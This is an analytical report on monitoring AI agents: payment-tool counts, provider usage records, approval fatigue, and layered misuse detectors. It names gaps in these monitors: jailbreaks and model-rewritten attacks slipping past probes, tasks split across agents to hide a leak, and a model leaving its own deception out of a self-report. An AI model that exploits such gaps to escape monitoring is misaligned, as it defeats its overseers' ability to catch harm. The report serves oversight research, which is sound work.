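Payment tools are an example of how misleading a count of tools can be, and of why a regulator might want one. Stein had the model rate how far each server lets an agent make payments on its own. The lowest level is for servers with no payment functions. The second is for servers that only show information, such as a bank balance, and the third is for those that create a payment request for someone else to complete. Servers at the fourth level let an agent pay through a company such as Stripe or PayPal. Those at the top level let it pay directly, for instance by signing a cryptocurrency transfer with the user's private key. Human labellers agreed with the model's rating 83% of the time.

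Stein reports that the number of servers able to execute payments rose about 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Payment servers seem to have multiplied at about the same rate as published tools overall, which grew 36-fold over the same period. Stein also reports a trend toward direct payment in cryptocurrency. Such transfers are harder to reverse than card payments and receive less regulatory oversight.

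The count was part of a trial with UK financial authorities, including the Bank of England. Regulators could use a sudden rise in one kind of payment tool to decide which companies to interview or whose usage data to request. One danger they have in mind is an "agent bank run", in which many agents with similar training withdraw money at once. Stein describes such risks as mostly theoretical so far. Detecting such a run in advance would require data that a tool catalogue does not contain, such as agents' share of all transactions and how closely their actions coincide.

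In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a letter to a parliamentary committee dated 1 April 2026, the Bank's deputy governor Sarah Breeden wrote that financial firms did not yet appear to be using agents in ways that threatened the whole financial system. She added that the risks could increase rapidly, and that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee had asked for more work on agents in payments and markets.

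By then there were well over a thousand payment servers, but people were still making most of the payments. In a speech on 30 June, *Agents of change* (2026), Breeden said that shoppers and merchants had so far used agents mainly for recommendations, and that humans completed the transactions. In September, PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026) reported a similar view from Visa's chief executive.

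Cryptocurrency payments look at first like an exception. The x402 system lets an agent buy data or computing power with a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency designed to hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined every x402 payment they could identify on the Base blockchain between September 2025 and June 2026. They found 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million, an average of about 32 cents each.

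In 21% of these payments, a wallet paid itself or the money circulated within a closed group of wallets. Another 64% passed between wallets that the researchers could link to each other, for example because the same source had funded them. Some of those linked wallets may belong to honest companies that manage money for many customers' agents, so Ling and colleagues argue only that the payments are not evidence of independent demand, not that all of them are fake.

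That leaves 15% of payments, some of which may also be internal. By value, at most $20.3 million was not demonstrably circular, and only $187,861 clearly reached a service in the system's main catalogue. The number of payments is easy to inflate because intermediaries cover the transaction fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that reproducing all 136.7 million payments would incur about $356,000 in fees.

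The sellers' side resembles Stein's catalogue. The 25,163 paid resources on offer were mostly near-duplicates and named just 811 recipients. Only 249 of those recipients had ever earned $10 or more. Agents' payments may still be growing from this small base, as PYMNTS's *AI Micropayments Point to Crypto’s Role in Agentic Commerce* (2026) reported in October. But the counts of payment servers (1,578) and payments (136.7 million) don't measure how much money agents are spending on anyone's behalf.

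### Monitoring at the tool layer

Stein proposes that governments monitor the tools agents use as well as the text models produce. The main advantage is early warning. An unofficial Google Calendar server appeared on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added a calendar tool to its chatbot and eight months before OpenAI did. A Coinbase wallet server appeared in January 2025, and an official version followed in April. Information about these tools is public and in a standard format, so a regulator can collect it automatically without asking companies for permission.

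Stein compares counting published tools with other methods. Scraping company websites also gives early signs but often lacks detail. Interviews can uncover private and high-stakes uses, but they are expensive and tend to come months or years later. Usage data from providers is more precise, but regulators may not be able to get it, and providers may not monitor the highest-stakes uses. Counting tools therefore works best as a first scan for deciding where to investigate.

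Counting published tools works best when the tools are narrow. If thousands of people began downloading a tool that guesses passwords, security agencies could warn of a new criminal capability before the first victims came forward. A count could also show how many hospital suppliers had started to publish tools for ordering medication. It would not identify or stop a harmful act in either case. In the earlier arithmetic, a count can help a provider or regulator decide what to cover, but it does not improve recall or response speed.

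General-purpose tools are a bigger problem, and they are becoming more common. A browser tool's catalogue entry is the same whether agents use the tool to read the news or to steal from bank accounts, and attackers have already used general code-execution tools for cyber espionage. Stein suggests also tracking "skills", published instructions that tell an agent how to combine tools for a particular job. This would show some of how the tools are used, but only by people who publish their instructions. It would not help with agents that write their own tools as they need them, a practice that Stein says would make counting published tools useless.

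Looking at tools one at a time also misses harm from combining them. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026), an analysis of 90,200 MCP tools, found that securing them requires studying chains of tools as well as individual tools. A public catalogue doesn't record which tools a deployer has connected to the same agent.

Removing a dangerous tool would not achieve much in most cases. Tang and colleagues found 18 tools that send email through Gmail, and 98.5% of the tools they could classify had at least one close substitute. Restrictions are more likely to work if the service that carries out the action imposes them. All 18 Gmail tools, for example, have to go through Google.

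For payments, that means the wallet or the bank. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, suggested registering wallets that agents control, capping what they can spend and flagging unusual transactions. A cap works whichever MCP server the agent uses, and would also apply to payments made through the newer standards that Stein's count leaves out. Bank Underground's *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026) describes several of these standards, along with card companies' efforts to let agents prove their identity. These controls are harder to apply when an agent uses a general-purpose browser tool to type its user's card number into an ordinary checkout page, because the payment may look to the bank as though the user made it.

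## Usage records from providers

A provider's records show which tools agents called, whereas downloads show which tools developers installed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on two sets of such records from late 2025 and early 2026. One was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, the interface through which deployers' software sends requests to Claude. This sample covers thousands of customers but shows each call in isolation. The other set covers whole sessions, but only in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, which people use mostly for programming.

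### How Claude labelled the calls

Privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from reading customers' conversations, so Claude did the labelling. For each call, it read the deployer's standing instructions and the conversation up to that point. It then judged how risky the action was, how independently the agent was working, whether a person took part, what safeguards applied and whether anyone could undo the action. It could also answer that the context was insufficient to judge.

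Claude scored risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. A risk score of 1 means nothing bad follows if the action goes wrong, and a 10 means it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score means the agent is following explicit instructions, and a high one means it is working on its own. Anthropic relied on Claude's general judgement instead of setting strict criteria for each score. The scores are therefore better for comparing actions than for measuring any one of them, and an action that scores 6 for risk is not necessarily twice as risky as one that scores 3.

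Software then grouped similar actions and averaged their scores. Anthropic introduced this way of studying its records in 2024 with a tool called Clio. In Clio, a model summarised each conversation, software sorted the summaries into groups, and a model described each group without the private details. Analysts saw the descriptions instead of the conversations, and never saw groups that were too small. The 2026 study likewise left out groups with too few calls or customers. These are some of the groups with the highest scores:

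| What the agents were doing | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Adding hidden code that steals access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

Anthropic believes many of the apparent thefts were security tests. It also cannot tell whether anyone carried out the trades that Claude ordered.

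An average can also hide the worst cases. If 990 calls in a group score 1 for risk and the other ten score 10, the group's average is 1.09. And if only a handful of customers use Claude for something dangerous, their group may be too small to appear. The method works well for describing ordinary use, but it can miss rare misuse.

### What the million calls show

Anthropic found that 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for approval. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of calls. Most actions were low-risk, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, a smaller share than the 90% of downloads that Stein attributed to software and other IT work.

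At a rate of 0.8%, a million calls would include 8,000 irreversible actions. Checking each for one minute would take 133 hours, or about 17 reviewers working an eight-hour day. A classifier could check them for far less money. It therefore seems realistic for a provider to examine every irreversible action, even if it only samples the rest, as long as it can tell which actions are irreversible.

Claude labelled 0.8% of nearly a million calls, or about 8,000, as irreversible. Chance variation in the sample shifts that share by only about 0.02 percentage points either way, but labelling errors matter much more. If Claude wrongly labelled 0.4% of the reversible calls as irreversible, those errors would account for about 4,000 of the 8,000. It may also have missed some irreversible calls. Whether someone can undo the deletion of a file depends on whether a backup exists, which the conversation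 may not mention.

The figure is also a share of calls, so it can understate the share of agents that do something irreversible. Suppose that one coding agent makes 970 edits, all reversible, while ten office agents each make three calls to move a meeting, the last of which sends an email. Then 1% of the 1,000 calls are irreversible, but ten of the 11 agents have taken an irreversible action. Anthropic acknowledges that its sample gives extra weight to work that takes many steps, such as programming.

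The 73% for human involvement is probably too high. In a manual check, Anthropic found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported that no person was involved, but sometimes reported a person when there was none. A transcript can contain someone's words even though nobody is steering the agent, for example when the agent moderates users' messages. At least 27% of calls therefore seem to have had no person involved at the time. Some deployers may review the work later, but Anthropic cannot see those reviews.

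These percentages also don't show how much the groups overlap. Anywhere from none to all of the 8,000 irreversible calls could be among the 270,000 with no person involved.

### How long agents work alone

Claude Code's records allow a more direct measure of independence, the length of a turn. A turn is the stretch of work before the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months.

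The 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined somewhat. Anthropic suggests that it declined because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and because people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

An agent that acts once every five seconds takes 540 actions in a 45-minute turn. During the turn, only an automated check or a user who happens to be watching can stop a harmful action.

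The rise was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic infers that it came partly from users learning to trust the product and trying more ambitious tasks, not only from better models. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

A turn's length is an imperfect measure of how much an agent does alone. A faster model finishes the same work sooner, and an agent that splits a task among other agents can do more in less time. Turns could get shorter while the number of unsupervised actions rises, so the decline after January doesn't show that people had begun to supervise more closely.

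### From approving to interrupting

At the time of the study, Claude Code asked for permission before it changed a file or ran a command, unless the user had turned this off. With full auto-approval, it never asked. Users with fewer than 50 sessions chose full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions.

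Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work, watch what it does and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic concludes that regulators should focus on whether people can monitor the agent and intervene, rather than require them to approve every action.

A less reassuring explanation is that people may stop approving actions because it is tedious, and interrupt because the agent is slow or has misunderstood them. Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32% the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A correction can prevent harm, but none of the common reasons on Anthropic's list is specifically about danger.

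Interruptions per turn can also rise while interruptions per action fall. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of Claude Code, found that a novice's prompt led to about five actions and an expert's to about 12. If novices interrupt 5% of turns and experts 9%, novices interrupt about once per 100 actions and experts about once per 133. The comparison is rough because the later study rated people's knowledge of the task, not their experience with Claude Code.

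The experienced users were also an unusual group. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February was averaging about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start.

The API sample has a similar pattern. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come more often from experienced users. But it has no figures for interruptions on the API, so it cannot show that people there were watching the agent instead of approving each step.

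Claude Code also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of the stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval for an action. These pauses can prevent misunderstandings, but only when the agent detects its own uncertainty.

Later data suggest that the approvals experienced users gave up had provided little protection. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests, though they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. A research company also recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell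 from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had less to lose in a test environment than they would on their own projects, so people may be more careful in real work. Even so, the decline within a session is consistent with approval fatigue.

This experiment weakens the case for approving every action, but it doesn't show that interruptions are a good substitute, because nobody tested whether people watching an agent would have stopped the command in time.

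Anthropic has since given much of the job to software. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), published in March, announced a setting in which a classifier reviews each action before it runs and, unlike full auto-approval, can block it. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. The classifier blocked 89% of the commands used in the experiment. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, agreed that auto mode was better than constant approvals, but pointed to the remaining 11% and asked for more independent confirmation.

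Anthropic also compared the two approaches in real use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users had chosen their own settings, so some of the gap may come from differences in their work. The percentages also don't measure how common such harm is across all sessions, because the sample contained only flagged ones.

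The February figures for auto-approval are therefore out of date for Claude Code. A rising share of its actions now pass through the provider's classifier, which increases coverage whether or not the user is paying attention. Some actions still do not, since 25% of interactive sessions in the August figures started in a mode that skips all permission checks.

### What agents could do

People give agents much less freedom than the most capable models could use. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the horizons of public models at up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

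METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the usual method. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. The curve has this form:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

*p* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the time horizon (the value of *t* at which *p* is 50%), and *k* sets how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. If *k* were 1, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would complete 90% of three-hour tasks and 25% of 81-hour tasks.

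A time horizon therefore measures difficulty, not how long an agent runs. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent working at six times human speed would finish a 27-hour task in four and a half hours. An agent can also run for a long time without doing anything difficult. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

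The speed of agents complicates a comparison that Anthropic made in February. METR had put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, then a recent model, at nearly five hours of human work, while the 99.9th-percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic warned that the two figures were not directly comparable, but concluded that people give models less freedom than the models can handle, a gap it called a "deployment overhang". The two figures alone do not prove this gap, because an agent seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes. The median turn of 45 seconds is better evidence, because at the same speed it would equal only about five minutes of human work.

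Researchers disagree about how well time horizons describe real work. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. However, a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anything from 12 to 62 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans two to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI models. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

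*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data OpenAI and Google published on their own research work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Real tasks are messier than METR's, and success on them is harder to define. METR cautions that its tasks are unusually self-contained and that agents did worse on messier ones.

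The size of the overhang is thus uncertain, but even a modest one matters for monitoring, because users can let an existing model run for an hour instead of a minute whenever they like. Unsupervised activity would then increase without a new release that the provider could plan for.

### Usage later in 2026

Usage shifted toward more consequential work. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software, such as deploying programs and configuring systems, rose from 14% to 21%. Mistakes in this work can immediately affect a live service.

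A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to around ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100. Claude, which again did the labelling, attributed about 70% of planning decisions (what to do) to people, but only 20% of execution decisions (how to do it). When users left most of the planning to Claude as well, it took about 16 actions per prompt.

This division of labour could make some mistakes hard to notice. In the budget meeting example, the user makes the planning decision, which is to move the meeting. Whether to edit one meeting or the whole weekly series is an execution decision, and people make only about one in five of those.

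The study excluded non-interactive use, in which other software starts the agent. Anthropic describes such use as a substantial share of activity and a priority for future research. It is probably the most important part to monitor, because no user is present to interrupt the agent.

OpenAI's figures indicate faster growth. The Next Web reported that active users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, increased fivefold in the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who had asked for at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. If both figures cover the same group, about 50 times as many users made such requests. By OpenAI's count, more than a tenth of users also ran three or more Codex agents at once at some point each week, though a person can closely watch only one at a time.

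Codex has also spread beyond programmers. OpenAI says that its average lawyer or recruiter now uses Codex to produce more than 85% of their output, measured in tokens, and that its average engineer uses it for 99%. An OpenAI chart that Willison (2026) described in September shows that the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. OpenAI's staff get early access to its models, so they are a poor guide to how other people work now, though perhaps a better guide to how other people will work later.

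As The Next Web points out, all the Codex figures come from OpenAI, which profits if people believe its agents are spreading. Anthropic has the same interest in its own statistics. Outsiders can rarely check either company's figures. However, Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a trial in which three outside groups designed their own studies of the company's usage data. Anthropic collected the data for them with the privacy-preserving tool it now calls Anthropic Insights. The researchers could choose the questions and analyse the results, but they depended on Anthropic's records and software.

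Neither company's records cover the use of open-weight models, rivals' services or exchanges under zero data retention contracts.

### Linking requests into tasks

Anthropic says that even where it has the records, it has no reliable way to link separate API requests into sessions. Each request includes the conversation so far, but that history is not always enough to link requests, because a deployer's software can shorten or rewrite it to save money. The software can also hand part of a task to a second agent, which starts a new conversation with only the instructions it needs.

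Suppose one agent summarises a confidential document and a second agent emails the summary to an outside address. The first agent's conversation contains no email, and the second's contains no sign that the text was confidential. A detector could therefore miss the leak even if it examined both conversations.

Grouping requests by account, as Anthropic's hierarchical summarisation does, only partly solves this. If the account belongs to a deployer with thousands of users, the two halves of the leak are mixed in with other users' requests. Requests that arrive close together may belong to the same task or come from two unrelated users.

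In Claude Code, Anthropic controls the software and can follow a task from start to finish. On the API, it would need deployers to label requests that belong to the same task, as they can already assign an ID to each user. An honest deployer might well add these labels to find its own agents' mistakes, but a fraudster would not. Anthropic calls for research across the industry on ways to link requests while protecting privacy.

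## Tests of automated detectors

Even when a provider has every request in a task and can link them, its detectors must still recognise the harm, using little enough computation to run on all traffic. Providers increasingly use layered detectors, in which a detector that needs little computation screens everything and passes doubtful cases to a more accurate one that needs more. These detectors have low error rates in published tests. But the tests mostly cover harms that the testers already knew about, and when harm is rare, even a low error rate can produce far more false flags than correct ones.

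### How a layered detector saves money

Suppose that an accurate classifier costs one unit of computing per exchange. A provider could instead run a weaker classifier, at a third of the price, on everything and pass on only the most suspicious 10%. The average cost per exchange would then be:

1/3 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.43

The weaker classifier now accounts for 77% of the computation, so further savings have to come from this first stage. A probe can replace it with almost no extra computation, because it reuses numbers the model already computes while writing. If the probe sends 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, the average computation per exchange falls to about 0.055 units, an eighth of the previous figure. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built two systems with these proportions at Anthropic and describe them in *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

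The probe itself is a short calculation. At each token, the model produces a long list of internal numbers, *x*. The probe multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*x* + *b*))

Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* from exchanges labelled harmful or harmless. Cunningham and colleagues also average the score over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd word cannot make a whole exchange look harmful. They estimate that a probe on an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 operations per token. Even a separate classifier with only 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many.

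When a probe screens exchanges and escalates suspicious ones to a classifier, the system's recall is the product of the two stages' recall, and its false-positive rate is the product of their false-positive rates. If the probe escalates 95% of harmful exchanges and the classifier flags 90% of those, the system flags 85.5%. The classifier cannot catch harmful exchanges that the probe misses, so engineers make the probe oversensitive. Wrongly escalating an exchange uses some extra computing but does not by itself cause a refusal.

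### Anthropic's tests on weapons questions

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first system of this kind, which had one classifier for prompts and another for responses. Further testing exposed weaknesses in judging the two separately, so Cunningham and colleagues replaced them with a single classifier that reads each response together with its prompt. They then added a first stage that uses less compute, and finally a probe.

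To test each version, Cunningham and colleagues had people try to break it. The testers received eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and looked for one strategy that would get detailed answers to all of them. A model graded each answer against what an unprotected model would give. The researchers counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when a strategy got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half as much detail as the unprotected model's.

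| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

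The evidence that the final system costs less is much stronger than the evidence that it is more secure. It had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but testers found only one, which is too few for a firm ranking. If its true rate were the same as the first system's, testers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. If its rate were the same as that of the two-stage system without a probe, they would have found one or none about half the time.

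The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found a strategy that worked on all eight questions. This is reassuring, but someone may still find one. Nobody in the bounty programme found one against the two-stage version without a probe either, yet expert testers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Srikumar and Nguyen's figures for the fall in computing overhead, from 23% to about 1%, are correct, with some qualifications. Anthropic gives the 2025 system's overhead more exactly as 23.7%. The 2026 paper's comparison of systems gives only relative costs. If the 2025 system cost the same as the first system in that comparison, the final system's overhead would be 3.5% of 23.7%, or about 0.8%. Anthropic's figure is roughly 1%, "if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic". Opus was a large model, and the same classifier would add a larger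 percentage to the cost of running a smaller one. On a model that cost a fifth as much to run, 1% could become about 5%.

The improvement in refusals depends more on the baseline. Anthropic reports that refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% of queries with the 2025 system to 0.05% with the final one. In the paper's comparison, the first system refused only 0.073%, so the drop is about a third. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The 0.05% comes from a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, in which the probe escalated 5.5% of exchanges and the second stage cleared about 99% of those.

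The final decision gives a weight of 0.55 to the probe's score and 0.45 to the classifier's. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, a similar combination did better than either detector alone, because the two detectors tended to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues cut these exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, so the test provides little evidence about the very long conversations that agents can produce.

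### Google's tests on cyberattacks

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind paper by Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), found that prompt length mattered a great deal in detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained probes to recognise such requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared them with Gemini models instructed to do the same job. These requests are hard to detect because an attacker's can closely resemble a defender's. The probes examined only the prompts, not the responses.

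None of the test prompts appeared in training, and the test sets were designed to differ from the training data. The harmless prompts included ordinary coding prompts, security questions that experts chose to resemble attacks, and coding prompts padded to an average of more than 900,000 tokens. The harmful prompts included direct requests, conversations that gradually turned malicious, known jailbreaks, and attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

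| Test set | Simple probe | Improved probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmless prompts wrongly flagged* | | | |
| Ordinary coding | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Very long coding prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| *Attacks missed* | | | |
| Short, direct requests | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Gradual conversations | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
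| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten by a model | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The simple probe averages its score over the whole prompt, so a short harmful passage barely changes the average for a very long prompt. The improved probe averages over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest average. This reduced misses on very long prompts from 99% to 3% without training on long prompts. Training on them also worked, but cost 22 times as much.

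Kramár and colleagues then combined the improved probe with Gemini. The probe's classification is used when its score is very low or very high, and Gemini classifies the prompts in between. When Gemini 2.5 Flash handled about 8% of prompts, the combination made fewer errors than either detector alone. A version that cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt was also more accurate than Flash. But the error bars are wide, and Kramár and colleagues warn against trusting the exact order of the methods.

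"Fewer errors" here means a lower weighted average of errors, in which a false flag on an ordinary prompt counts ten times as much as a missed attack because almost all real prompts are harmless. This weighting is sensible for a product with many users, but it allows a detector to miss a large share of attacks and still have a low overall error. The improved probe had an overall error of 2.64% but missed 42.5% of the rewritten attacks. Google has put probes of this kind into Gemini, though Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the detector.

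### A model that assesses its own conversations

Self-assessment, the technique that Zhang and colleagues developed at Anthropic, has no separate classifier. After each response, the company's software adds a short instruction asking Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then writes a compact report in a fixed format, with five parts:

1. whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request
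2. what kind of harm it involves
3. a priority score for human review
4. whether Claude refused
5. one sentence explaining the assessment

The user doesn't see the instruction or the report, and neither becomes part of the later conversation. 凤凰网's *难怪Claude突然封号* (2026), a Chinese news article about the method, gives two examples. In one, Claude wrote ransomware for a user who called it a security exercise, then gave the conversation a priority of 10 and recorded that it had not refused. In the other, Claude had refused, and the case received a 5.

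Self-assessment takes little extra computing because the model keeps its intermediate calculations for the conversation in a temporary store, called the KV cache, while it writes. A separate classifier would have to process a 20,000-token conversation from the beginning, while self-assessment adds only the instruction and a few tokens of output. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审* (2026), an earlier article on the same site, reports that the extra computing on real traffic is under 2%.

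On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of those the classifier rated high-priority, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Nobody established which conversations were truly harmful, so these figures measure agreement between the two detectors, and the 78% is not strictly recall.

The difference could be large. If the stronger classifier recognises 80% of harmful conversations and self-assessment flags 78% of those, self-assessment catches 62% of all harmful conversations, plus any it finds among the 20% that the stronger classifier missed. Its true recall could be anywhere from 62% to 82%. The false-positive rate is uncertain for the same reason, since the test counts a flag as false whenever the stronger classifier labels the conversation harmless, even if self-assessment is right.

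The training may also make Claude more likely to agree with the stronger classifier in the test. According to 凤凰网, Claude learned from example assessments written by a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. A second round of training rewarded Claude partly for giving priority scores close to that model's. If the stronger classifier makes the same mistakes as Mythos Preview, Claude could agree with it by learning those mistakes.

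Some evidence supports Zhang and colleagues' argument that self-assessment will improve as models do. 凤凰网 reports a test on four models of different sizes, in which recall rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest at the same false-positive rate. This shows that larger models of one generation judge better, but not that they will keep up as misuse also becomes more sophisticated.

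O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, raises the objection that Claude is judging itself. If a prompt has persuaded Claude to help with something harmful, the same prompt may persuade it that nothing was wrong. A small separate classifier understands less, but a prompt that persuaded Claude may not have persuaded the classifier. O'Shei expects companies to pair self-assessment with fixed rules that the model's arguments cannot override.

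The ransomware example partly answers the objection, because Claude reported a request that it had just fulfilled. Judging a conversation is a different task from continuing it, and a model can be better at one than the other. But the example was chosen to illustrate the method, so it doesn't show how often Claude reports harmful requests it has fulfilled. The objection is also more serious for an agent's own misbehaviour than for misuse, because a model that deliberately deceives its user has a reason to leave the deception out of its report, whereas a model that a fraudster has tricked has no such reason.

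Anthropic uses self-assessment mainly after the fact. 凤凰网 reports that when the company tested using it to block attacks as they happened, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%. One likely reason is that attackers can see a block, unlike a silent flag, and try something else. Every night, software groups the flags by organisation and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in one day to the safety team. A conversation that takes place just after one night's grouping therefore waits almost 24 hours before anyone could see it, which is too long to stop most of what an agent does.

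### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose that a provider handles a million conversations, 1,000 of them harmful, and that the detector's 78% detection rate and 1% false positive rate hold for real harm. The detector flags 780 of the harmful conversations and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so only about 7% of its flags are correct. If just 100 of the million are harmful, it flags 78 harmful conversations and 9,999 harmless ones, and less than 1% of its flags are correct.

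If *h* is the share of conversations that are harmful, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are right is:

*rh* / (*rh* + *f*(1 − *h*))

When few conversations are harmful, the share of flags that are correct depends much more on the false-positive rate than on recall. With 1,000 harmful conversations, perfect recall would raise that share only from 7% to 9%, while reducing the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it from 7% to 44%.

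Anthropic's contractors had about 133 million exchanges without the company's classifiers, and Anthropic later ran Claude Sonnet 5 over the contractors' side of them. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate would have produced about 1.3 million false flags. The Next Web reports that the review flagged 1,197 transcripts, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. That is a manageable number, but it does not show how much harm the review missed.

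Priority scores can shorten the queue. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 harmful conversations are high-priority, and that the detector flags 94% of them, or 282, and gives them all high scores. If 5% of the false flags also get high scores, reviewers who read only high-scoring flags will see about 500 false alarms, and 36% of the cases they read will be harmful. But nobody will read the other 498 correct flags.

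A second detector can do better if its mistakes differ from the first one's. Suppose a more expensive model rereads all 10,770 flagged conversations, keeps 90% of the correct flags and rejects 98% of the false ones. That leaves 702 correct flags and 200 false ones, so 78% of the remaining flags are correct. Recall falls from 78% to 70%, and the expensive model reads only about 1% of the traffic. In practice it may do less well, because it is more likely to flag a harmless conversation if the first model did.

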